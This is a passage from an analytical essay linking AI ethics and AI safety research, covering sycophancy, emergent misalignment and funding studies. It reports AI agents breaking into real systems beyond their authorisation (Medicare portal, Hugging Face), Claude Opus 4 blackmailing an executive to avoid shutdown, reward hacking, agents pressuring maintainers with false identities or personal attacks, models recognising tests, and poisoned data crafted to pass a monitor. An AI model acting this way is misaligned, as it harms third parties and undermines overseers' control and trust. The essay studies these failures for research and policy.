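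*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed such failures as accidents. In the definition that Raji and Dobbe quote, an accident happens when a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains the paper's example of a household robot, which might break valuable objects if rewarded for cleaning quickly, or avoid looking at a mess if rewarded for seeing none.

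The health-care algorithm fits this definition of an accident, although Amodei and colleagues left fairness to other work, which they strongly supported. They sorted failures by where the design process went wrong, while researchers in AI ethics often start with who gets hurt, so the same failure can belong in both classifications.

But not every biased system has the wrong goal. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure could come from the goal, what the system learned, how it carried out its task, or a combination of these. The pneumonia model described earlier had a sensible goal, but it learned from misleading records that patients with asthma were at low risk, so a better goal would not have helped those patients. Researchers therefore have to find the cause of a present failure before they can argue that a future one will resemble it.

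### Flattery and bad lessons from data

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. The ratings are a proxy for quality, much as cost was a proxy for need. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can produce flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Anthropic lists sycophancy among common alignment failures, alongside deception.

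A chatbot's flattery can be annoying to some users and dangerous to others. Some of the lawsuits over ChatGPT allege that it encouraged users' delusions. But a chatbot may flatter users without any plan to influence them, only because it has learned which kinds of answer earn good ratings.

Other biases are harder for users to notice. In an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes asking models how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude, Anthropic's model, gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not in Google or OpenAI. Evans regards today's chatbots as a success for alignment but thinks systems trusted with bigger decisions will have to be much more reliable. A slight bias that could cost one investor money could affect a whole country if the system were advising a finance ministry.

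Training data can also cause problems on subjects it doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

Soligo et al. (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model can fit the insecure examples by behaving badly in general or by behaving badly only when writing code. They found that the general solution fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict the original result.

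Training data can pass a screen for harmful examples and still make a model misaligned. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The setup deliberately favoured Claude, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training data does this kind of damage.

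The AI supply chain can affect how a model later behaves. If a developer buys data through several contractors, a harmful batch might pass through all of them unnoticed. The model might then misbehave months later on an unrelated task, and the developer would need good records to trace the problem to the batch's supplier.

Training data copied from the web may have caused one of the best-known failures in an AI safety test. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. It used blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios where its goals or existence were threatened. According to *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* in The Indian Express, the company now believes the behaviour originally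 came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The model's later training, based mostly on chat, had not done enough to discourage this.

If Anthropic is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appeared, because a model that imitates stories about evil machines may resist shutdown even if staying on wouldn't help it achieve any goal. Better training data might stop the imitation, but a system that had worked out that staying on was useful could resist shutdown regardless of its training data. Anthropic says its changes to training have eliminated the behaviour from Claude models, which fits the imitation explanation better.

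### Agents that broke into real systems

The blackmail test had no real victim, but in 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests. A few years earlier, most people would have called this a long-term risk.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on documents released to Australia's parliament to describe a breach by an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The company emailed an address meant for tips from the public,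 and nobody noticed the message until the next day.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, with no medical histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The known harm was therefore mostly to the government, which had to investigate and secure its systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said investigators would also ask why the government had not detected the breach itself. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk considered the breach a significant escalation, but urged policymakers to enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

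Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. Another agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency to complete a test, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

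These cases differ a lot in seriousness. None of the six that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the company warned against using them to estimate how often its models misbehave. The six cases were only an initial set, and a company that searches harder will usually find more.

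The best-documented incident is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and agents that got stuck on the test looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover its agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

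Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. In each case the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

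At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. It later decided that it had trusted those statements too much, and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It considered the damage more serious than anything it had previously reported, but did not think the incidents showed a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is conducting its own investigation.

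The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in the test that led to its own incident. Its *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

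Smaller incidents have happened in ordinary use too. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the list. In another case, cited by Anthropic (2026), a volunteer who maintains a popular software library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code.

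So far these incidents have done much less damage than the health-care algorithm, which gave too little help to many sick people. But the agents were capable of doing more damage than they did. Ranking research topics by harm already done would put the algorithm first, although researchers would learn more about how failures might grow by studying the agents.

### Were the agents following instructions?

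Security experts Alex Stamos and Alan Woodward argued that the models in the Hugging Face case had simply done what OpenAI asked, according to the LessWrong post *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just …*. On this view, OpenAI specified the task badly and failed to confine its agents properly. The post disputes this, citing other reports that agents had worked against OpenAI's internal restrictions.

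OpenAI's findings support part of both views. The test pushed the agents towards extreme measures. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. But the agents also ignored limits that at least some of them had recognised. One wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised but carried on. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join in, so the test alone cannot explain what happened.

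Training seems to have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents learned to probe their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and sometimes received rewards for doing so. Earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave a similar explanation in September, saying that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time.

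The agents' cheating did not raise their scores. Many already had the answers they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Unlike the algorithm in the hospital case, which optimized the stand-in its designers had chosen, these agents acted on their own mistaken idea of how the test worked.

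An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such attacks. Anthropic built a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and tested nine models in it. Eight never attacked, but the ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat, attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation left out a lot, but its results fit OpenAI's explanation.

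Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version with more such exercises averaged about 2.8. As with the crashes that Raji and Dobbe studied, a company decision is part of the explanation.

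In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees some of OpenAI's earlier incidents as early forms of the feared failure. He argues that a model already shows a weak version of instrumental convergence if it gets around its restrictions to finish a task when its user plainly would not want that. The Hugging Face case gives this view some support, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

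But Thorstad's doubt about how much power an agent would seek is still reasonable. The agents sought access to computers because they were trying to pass a test. They also differed from one another, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

### Where the resemblance may break

The cases have some features in common with a permanent loss of control, but none has all of them.

| Case | What the system pursued | Did it get round limits? | Could people correct it? |
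|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Cost, in place of need | No | Yes, by predicting illness instead |
| Flattering chatbot | Approval, in place of a good answer | No | Yes, by withdrawing or retraining it |
| Hugging Face agents | A passing score, in place of an honest solution | Yes | Yes, OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the model away |
| Permanent loss of control | Some goal that people did not intend | Yes | No |

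Today's failures and the ones feared later are most alike in the first column of answers, where every row describes a system that pursues something other than what people wanted. But the algorithm did nothing to protect its mistaken goal, and engineers who know how to replace a bad measure of illness may not know how to correct a system that resists them.

OpenAI compares the Hugging Face attack with a failure from about a decade ago, when an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and repeatedly collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers who studied that agent could have correctly predicted that more capable agents would also exploit flaws in their scoring, but it would have been much harder to predict that agents would cooperate to break into another company. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training that allowed agents to work together,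 which the boat-racing agent never had.

A mechanism can carry over from weak systems to strong ones with completely different consequences. An agent with a tendency to cheat looks harmless if it can't find a security flaw. If a later model has the same tendency and can find the flaw, the harm may appear suddenly, without any change in what the training rewarded. AISI admits it accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

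Earlier tests can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models. Three months later, AISI had its incident with Mythos 5. The models and tests were different, so the April result was not necessarily wrong, but it was a poor guide to the later incident.

Some lessons carry over to larger models. Anthropic used AI agents to develop ways of reducing common failures in small models, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is useful evidence over a modest range, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a system that could understand the method and had some reason to resist it.

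Even the same kind of bad training can have different effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which made it misbehave on all sorts of subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary model on ethical questions that did not involve grading. But when the researchers made it clear that a response would be graded, it did things it otherwise refused to do. Nobody could have predicted from the first experiment alone how far the damage would spread in the second.

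### Models that recognise tests

Researchers usually learn about dangerous behaviour by setting up tests that might elicit it. These tests become unreliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. It may look safer than it is because it behaves better when it thinks someone is assessing it, or more dangerous because it reasons that nothing it does in a simulation can hurt anyone.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped if the target had been real. AISI had a similar problem in its October follow-up, where newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often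 said they were being tested.

The results also varied greatly between tests. Mythos 5, with its 80% rate in one simulation, never attacked in Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face incident. A developer that ran only the second test might have concluded that the model was safe. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried an impossible task that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

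More testing would help, but it can establish only so much. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. A company whose agents perform a million tasks a day could still see up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both. If the model can distinguish every test from real tasks, even 3 million passes might provide very little evidence of how it behaves outside testing.

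One response is to study real use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures will appear only once people use models in the full range of real situations, and describes how OpenAI can use a reasoning model to find these failures by looking at how users respond. This works well when a chatbot gives bad answers, since users can complain and the developer can fix the problem, but it is less suitable for failures that users don't notice.

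### Errors that cannot be undone

We could learn from the 2026 incidents only because they were recoverable. A maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's case. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour. OpenAI could shut down its tests, study the records and change its training. Even then, the investigators often started late. If an agent could do irreversible damage in a day, finding out 83 days later would not help.

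Fixing each failure after it happens also doesn't prevent new kinds of failure. Suppose that, as AI improves, 50 new kinds of serious failure appear one after another, and developers fix each one permanently. If each has a 1% chance of being irreversible the first time, the chance that at least one will be is about 40%. Developers who had recovered from the first 30 might feel confident, but the 31st would still have a 1% chance of being irreversible.

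The real odds could be much better or worse than this. Lessons from one failure may prevent several others, particularly if they share a cause. This is the strongest reason to expect present cases to help with future ones. If rewarding cheating caused both the boat's endless circles and the Hugging Face attack, removing those rewards might prevent later failures that nobody has imagined. But more capable systems could do more damage before anyone noticed, so the chance of an irreversible failure might rise each time. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the Hugging Face attack.

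## Which research serves both concerns, and where do they conflict?

Continuity of remedy means that one measure reduces both present and future harm. To test for it, we have to ask what a particular tool or rule would do for someone harmed today, what it would do about a severe future danger, and whether helping with one makes the other worse.

### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics set included every paper published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no such conference, so they took an earlier collection of mostly peer-reviewed papers and added work from 35 prominent laboratories and researchers. Both sets run to July 2025. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories,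 first from a list made for its own field and then from the two lists combined. To find overlap, they looked for papers from one field that fitted categories made for the other.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry that people cannot explain what AI systems do, that tests measure the wrong thing or give results that are hard to reproduce, and that governance is weak. But they approach these problems differently. On explanations, ethics researchers often ask whether a person refused a loan gets a reason they can act on, while safety researchers study a model's inner workings so they can monitor and control it. On governance, ethics papers mostly discuss who is liable, and safety papers discuss whether systems are technically reliable.

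Other problems are studied almost entirely by one field. Ethics researchers study racial disparity, facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, and the lack of any way to appeal a decision. Safety researchers study agents that tamper with their own rewards, collusion between agents, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Only the ethics papers discussed ways to involve affected people in the research.

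Near-term and long-term concerns may need different solutions even when they share a problem. Telling a loan applicant that another $3,000 of income would have changed the decision may give that person the explanation they need, but it would not help an engineer find out whether a model is deceiving its operators.

The earlier collection came from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed 383 papers found mainly through a search in November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noisy data and outliers, followed by poor monitoring and wrongly specified systems. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that about two thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested concrete fixes.

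People can do a lot of safety research without taking a view on extinction. But the review probably understates work on advanced AI, because it left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of that work first appears. It also searched for "robust", a term common in ordinary research on making software tolerate bad data. And a paper can bear on extinction without mentioning it. For example, the review's fourth-largest group, "lack of control enforcement", includes conflicts between an agent's goals and human preferences.

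### Two literatures that rarely meet

In the 2026 study, a language model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used these scores to sort the papers into four groups, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not get.

| Group | What its papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Stay within one field, or mention the other in passing | 3,373 |
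| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both sets of concerns but avoid the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and connect the concerns | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Discuss the other field mainly to reject its approach | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also includes papers that just keep to their subject. Someone writing about blurred images, for example, has no particular reason to discuss wage theft. The figure is therefore good evidence that the literatures rarely combine, but not that their authors are hostile to one another.

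The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

The fields overlap most directly on whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning is a subject of about 31% of the bridging papers and 10% of the disengaged ones. But none of the 59 bridging papers covers how to make systems withstand attacks, a subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Public oversight appears in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety field but only one of the 21 from ethics, although people harmed by today's systems would benefit from it too.

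### Records, audits and incident reports

A record of training data lists where each batch came from and the terms under which it was obtained. A novelist could use one to find out whether a developer had copied a particular book, without suing first. If a model began to behave maliciously, investigators could use the same record to trace the batch responsible and warn other developers who had bought it. Safety researchers also need to know what a model was trained on to judge whether it solved a problem or memorised the answer.

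Better data records do serve both concerns, but they show only where data came from, and people may still fail to predict what a model will learn from it. The data that Claude wrote to slip past Anthropic's screen would have looked just as harmless in a perfect record. Better records would not have fixed the health-care algorithm either, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. And a record that names a contractor will not include what the contractor paid its workers unless someone requires that information.

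Outside audits can also serve both concerns. One auditor might use paired applications to test a hiring program for bias, while another tests whether a model can break into a computer network. Both auditors need access that the developer controls, and neither can be trusted if the developer decides what they publish. Kasirzadeh proposes "safety science courts", expert panels from several disciplines that would audit models, try to replicate companies' claims and publish warnings, much as drug-safety committees do.

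But the two auditors may need to test different versions of a system. The first should test the product employers use, with all its filters. The second may need a version with its safeguards switched off, to find out what someone could do after removing them. A developer could pass one audit and fail the other, so if a law required only "an audit", companies might choose the cheaper one. Tests for dangerous abilities are also harder to trust. A simple hiring program scores an auditor's application as it would a real one, whereas an advanced model may detect a test and behave differently.

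For incident reporting, Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation. Suppose the clinic's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain that there is no need to call. The clinic might dismiss this as a fluke, but if twenty clinics reported similar cases, investigators could see that the fault lay in the model all twenty clinics rented. Near misses may also be the only warnings of severe risks. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, so a database limited to injuries would not have included it.

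But people can report only what they notice. An applicant rejected by a biased program sees an ordinary rejection, and a data worker bound by a confidentiality agreement may see the harm but be afraid to report it. Confidential reporting helps researchers prevent the next accident, because companies will admit more mistakes if nobody can punish them for it, but an injured patient needs to know whom to sue. A legislature could keep near misses confidential and make companies report injuries publicly. Companies would then have a reason to classify doubtful cases as near misses, so someone independent would have to check the classifications.

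### When a remedy for one harm worsens another

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run, study and change the model. Some papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample defend this because it makes people less dependent on a few companies. One argues that open weights protect users when a company changes its strategy, and another warns that access to AI may be colonial if it costs too much. Other papers raise concerns about misuse. Once many people have copied the weights, the company can no longer switch the model off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

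The disagreement only roughly follows the line between the two communities. Safety researchers run many of their experiments on open models, and open models can also cause present harms, as when someone adapts an image generator to undress people in photographs. One compromise is to release models in stages, giving outside researchers supervised access to the newest model and publishing its weights a year later if nothing alarming turns up. This would satisfy most people who want to study bias. It would do less for a small firm in Nairobi that wants to run the best model without paying a foreign supplier, and it would stop working once even year-old models were too dangerous to publish.

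Pausing development creates a different conflict. The pause that the 2023 letter called for might have given safety researchers time to catch up, but it would not have helped a patient whom an existing algorithm had wrongly ranked as healthy. Companies with no new models to release might even have sold their old ones to more hospitals and offices. A long pause could, however, slow data centre construction and give legislators time to write rules about bias.

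Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that talk of slowing AI down used to be nearly taboo in the safety community because people feared looking like Luddites. A pause that also stopped new uses in policing and hiring until someone had audited them would do more to reduce present harms, but it would be harder to pass because it would affect many more businesses.

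Cleaning training data for bias competes with testing for dangerous abilities mainly because both take staff and time before a release. A developer with enough money can do both, but some technical conflicts would remain on any budget. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. For example, a filter that associates the word "gay" with abuse might delete gay people's ordinary conversations along with the insults. They also cite a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either one alone. They recommend systematic research on how safeguards interact and who is harmed when they clash.

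Safety training can also harm the people it relies on, such as the badly paid workers who label violent and abusive text for filters. The 2026 study has "crowdworker abuse" as a risk on the ethics list and learning from human feedback as a remedy on the safety list, so the same person's work could fall under both.

Higher pay would remove part of this conflict at little cost. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 labelled passages and each worker labels 50 an hour, so the job takes 2,000 hours. Raising pay from $2 to $10 an hour would cost an extra $16,000 and would not make the filter worse. Workers would still spend 2,000 hours reading disturbing material, though shorter shifts and counselling might reduce the damage. The developer could instead have an AI system label most of the passages, but then the workers would lose the income and the filter might copy the system's mistakes.

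### Agreement without shared reasons

Several researchers have proposed ways for the two communities to cooperate despite such conflicts. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) suggested replacing that division with one between "societalists," who would develop AI for its benefits to society, and "intellectualists," who would develop it for its own sake. Baum recommended using present issues to win researchers over to the societalist side, because these issues are easier to explain and already matter to them. Researchers who came to see helping society as a normal part of their job would, Baum argued, still do it when advanced AI arrived.

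Baum also saw shared opportunities in technical research and in policy, such as training government officials who understand AI, but conceded that some technical work would interest only one side. A bigger weakness now is that the leading AI companies all claim to work for humanity's benefit. Almost anyone can call themselves a societalist, including people who reject every rule either community wants.

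In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could shape what happens later. They also suggest that people worried about present harms could learn from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. These are good reasons for the two groups to read each other's work, but they don't help decide whether to release a model's weights.

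*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests that the two groups could support the same policy without agreeing on why. It borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. Such agreements suit cases where people urgently need a rule but are unlikely to settle their deeper disagreement soon. One precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted without a common philosophy of rights.

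Stix and Maas thought such agreements could work in four areas: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. For example, two people can support the same limits on surveillance, one to protect privacy now and the other to keep a future regime from using surveillance to impose its values forever.

They also drew on three historical cases. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who united against missile defences helped prepare the way for an arms-control treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and reduced their field to a caricature. These cases make it plausible that open feuding harms a field, but three selected examples can't establish that unity brings success.

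Stix and Maas acknowledged several weaknesses in such an agreement. It is brittle, because the parties do not know where it will break down. A coalition for more careful publication might split as soon as someone proposed banning open weights. It is also a stopgap, and people who settle early on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led them to a better one. It may also be too vague to change anything. Everyone can agree that developers should be "responsible", but to create a certification scheme with named tests, they would have to decide what that means.

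The word "safety" has helped people cooperate in a similar way. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied the word to issues ranging from civil rights and job disruption to biosecurity. This allowed groups with very different worries to contribute to one document, but didn't settle what should happen when they competed for the same money.

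### Allies against whom?

Häggström, who works mainly on safety, makes a more political case for cooperation, arguing that both communities want caution and so should ally against "accelerationists", who think the greatest danger is that regulation will slow AI down. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same immediate problem, which is that companies do not know how to control their systems. Häggström also advises safety researchers to talk less about distant generations and more about the danger to people alive today.

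The philosopher Émile Torres instead groups safety researchers with accelerationists. As Häggström summarises the argument, the two share intellectual roots and an ambition to build superintelligence, and will join forces once the safety researchers think the technical problem is solved. Häggström rejects this but concedes that it fits some of the evidence, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and then kept racing. A third alliance appeared in a public debate in June 2023, when the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun in arguing that AI does not pose an existential risk. Which alliance makes sense therefore depends on the question people are trying to settle.

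Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp raise a deeper objection in AlgorithmWatch's position paper. They accept that work on present and long-term risks could in theory inform each other, but think this breaks down when one side treats extinction as categorically more important than anything else. A partner who holds that view will abandon work on present harms whenever the two conflict. This is a fair warning about the strictest longtermists, but it does not apply to people like Shulman and Thornley, whose case for government spending uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Someone who refuses to trade basic rights against any other benefit can be just as unwilling to compromise. That person and a strict longtermist can both still sign a specific agreement on incident reports, because it does not require them to rank the harms.

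Some people think the two communities need no bargain, because present and future harms both come from concentrated power. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, made a version of this argument in The Boston Globe in 2023. They wrote that companies have incentives to put their own interests first, and that this explains discrimination, surveillance and the danger to civilisation. They noted that companies claimed to want regulation but resisted proposals that threatened their business, such as to use less training data to reduce bias.

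If they are right, stricter liability and stronger competition law could reduce both kinds of harm. Their argument fits cases where a company saved money or gained customers by neglecting a known danger. It fits the health-care algorithm less well, since its designers seem to have made an honest mistake that a small charity could also have made. It also fits less well when governments or lone criminals misuse AI.

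Less concentrated power could also make some dangers worse. If a regulator split one leading AI company into five, each would have less influence over legislators and less control over its workers and customers. But the five might race harder than the one did, and each would have a reason to skip safety tests that delayed its next model. Papers from both fields in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample largely agree that competition undermines precautions. A regulator could require all five to pass the same independent tests before releasing a model. That would reduce the advantage of taking fewer precautions, but if the tests were expensive, only the largest companies could afford to compete.

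## How is research effort divided, and how should it be?

Researchers choose for themselves whether to study AI's present or future harms, funders choose which researchers to support, and conferences choose which papers to accept. We can see how these choices divide the work by looking at who writes papers together, what the papers are about and where the money goes.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They linked any two people who had written a paper together and dropped everyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors.

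They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, so it can't be an average of the two. It may also count links between "mixed" authors, whose papers contained keywords from both lists and who made up 51% of the network. If so, 83.1% overstates how much collaboration stays strictly inside safety or ethics.

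According to the paper's abstract, about 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. A few prolific people hold most of this network together, which makes the link between the communities look fragile, but the divide between safety and ethics adds little to this concentration. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.

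Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This is the better evidence of a divide, but part of the separation may come from how scattered the ethics community is, since only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other.

Co-authorship data can't show who reads or cites whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. If an engineer reads an ethics paper and changes a hiring program as a result, the data won't include that influence. A gap between co-authors also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Patients need both heart surgeons and cancer specialists, even though the two groups seldom write papers together.

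### What the papers are about

In a larger count of conference papers, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 34 papers to 1,282 and ethics from 318 to 1,213. Safety overtook ethics in 2025. Ethics kept a fairly steady share of all papers, although its share fell at the general machine-learning and language conferences. The two fields together made up only about 12% of papers in 2025, so either could still grow by attracting people who work on neither.

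The differences within each field are much larger than the difference between them.

| Topic | Field | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 |
| Privacy and surveillance | Ethics | 976 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Safety | 422 |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 |
| Environmental and societal impact | Ethics | 33 |
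| Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | Safety | 28 |

Data work and loss of control are much debated in public, but each accounts for little more than 1% of the papers in its own field. Someone who wants more research on unpaid data workers might reasonably object to the amount of research on fairness (1,778 papers) before the amount on catastrophe (28 papers).

Silva left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, so the true numbers are higher for every topic. Silva also chose a narrow definition of safety. Of the papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva classed only 27% the same way. Most of the others concerned the reliability of ordinary systems or general machine learning.

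### Money and staff

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform that itself makes grants, has the most detailed recent figures on safety funding. The figures below were current on 1 November.

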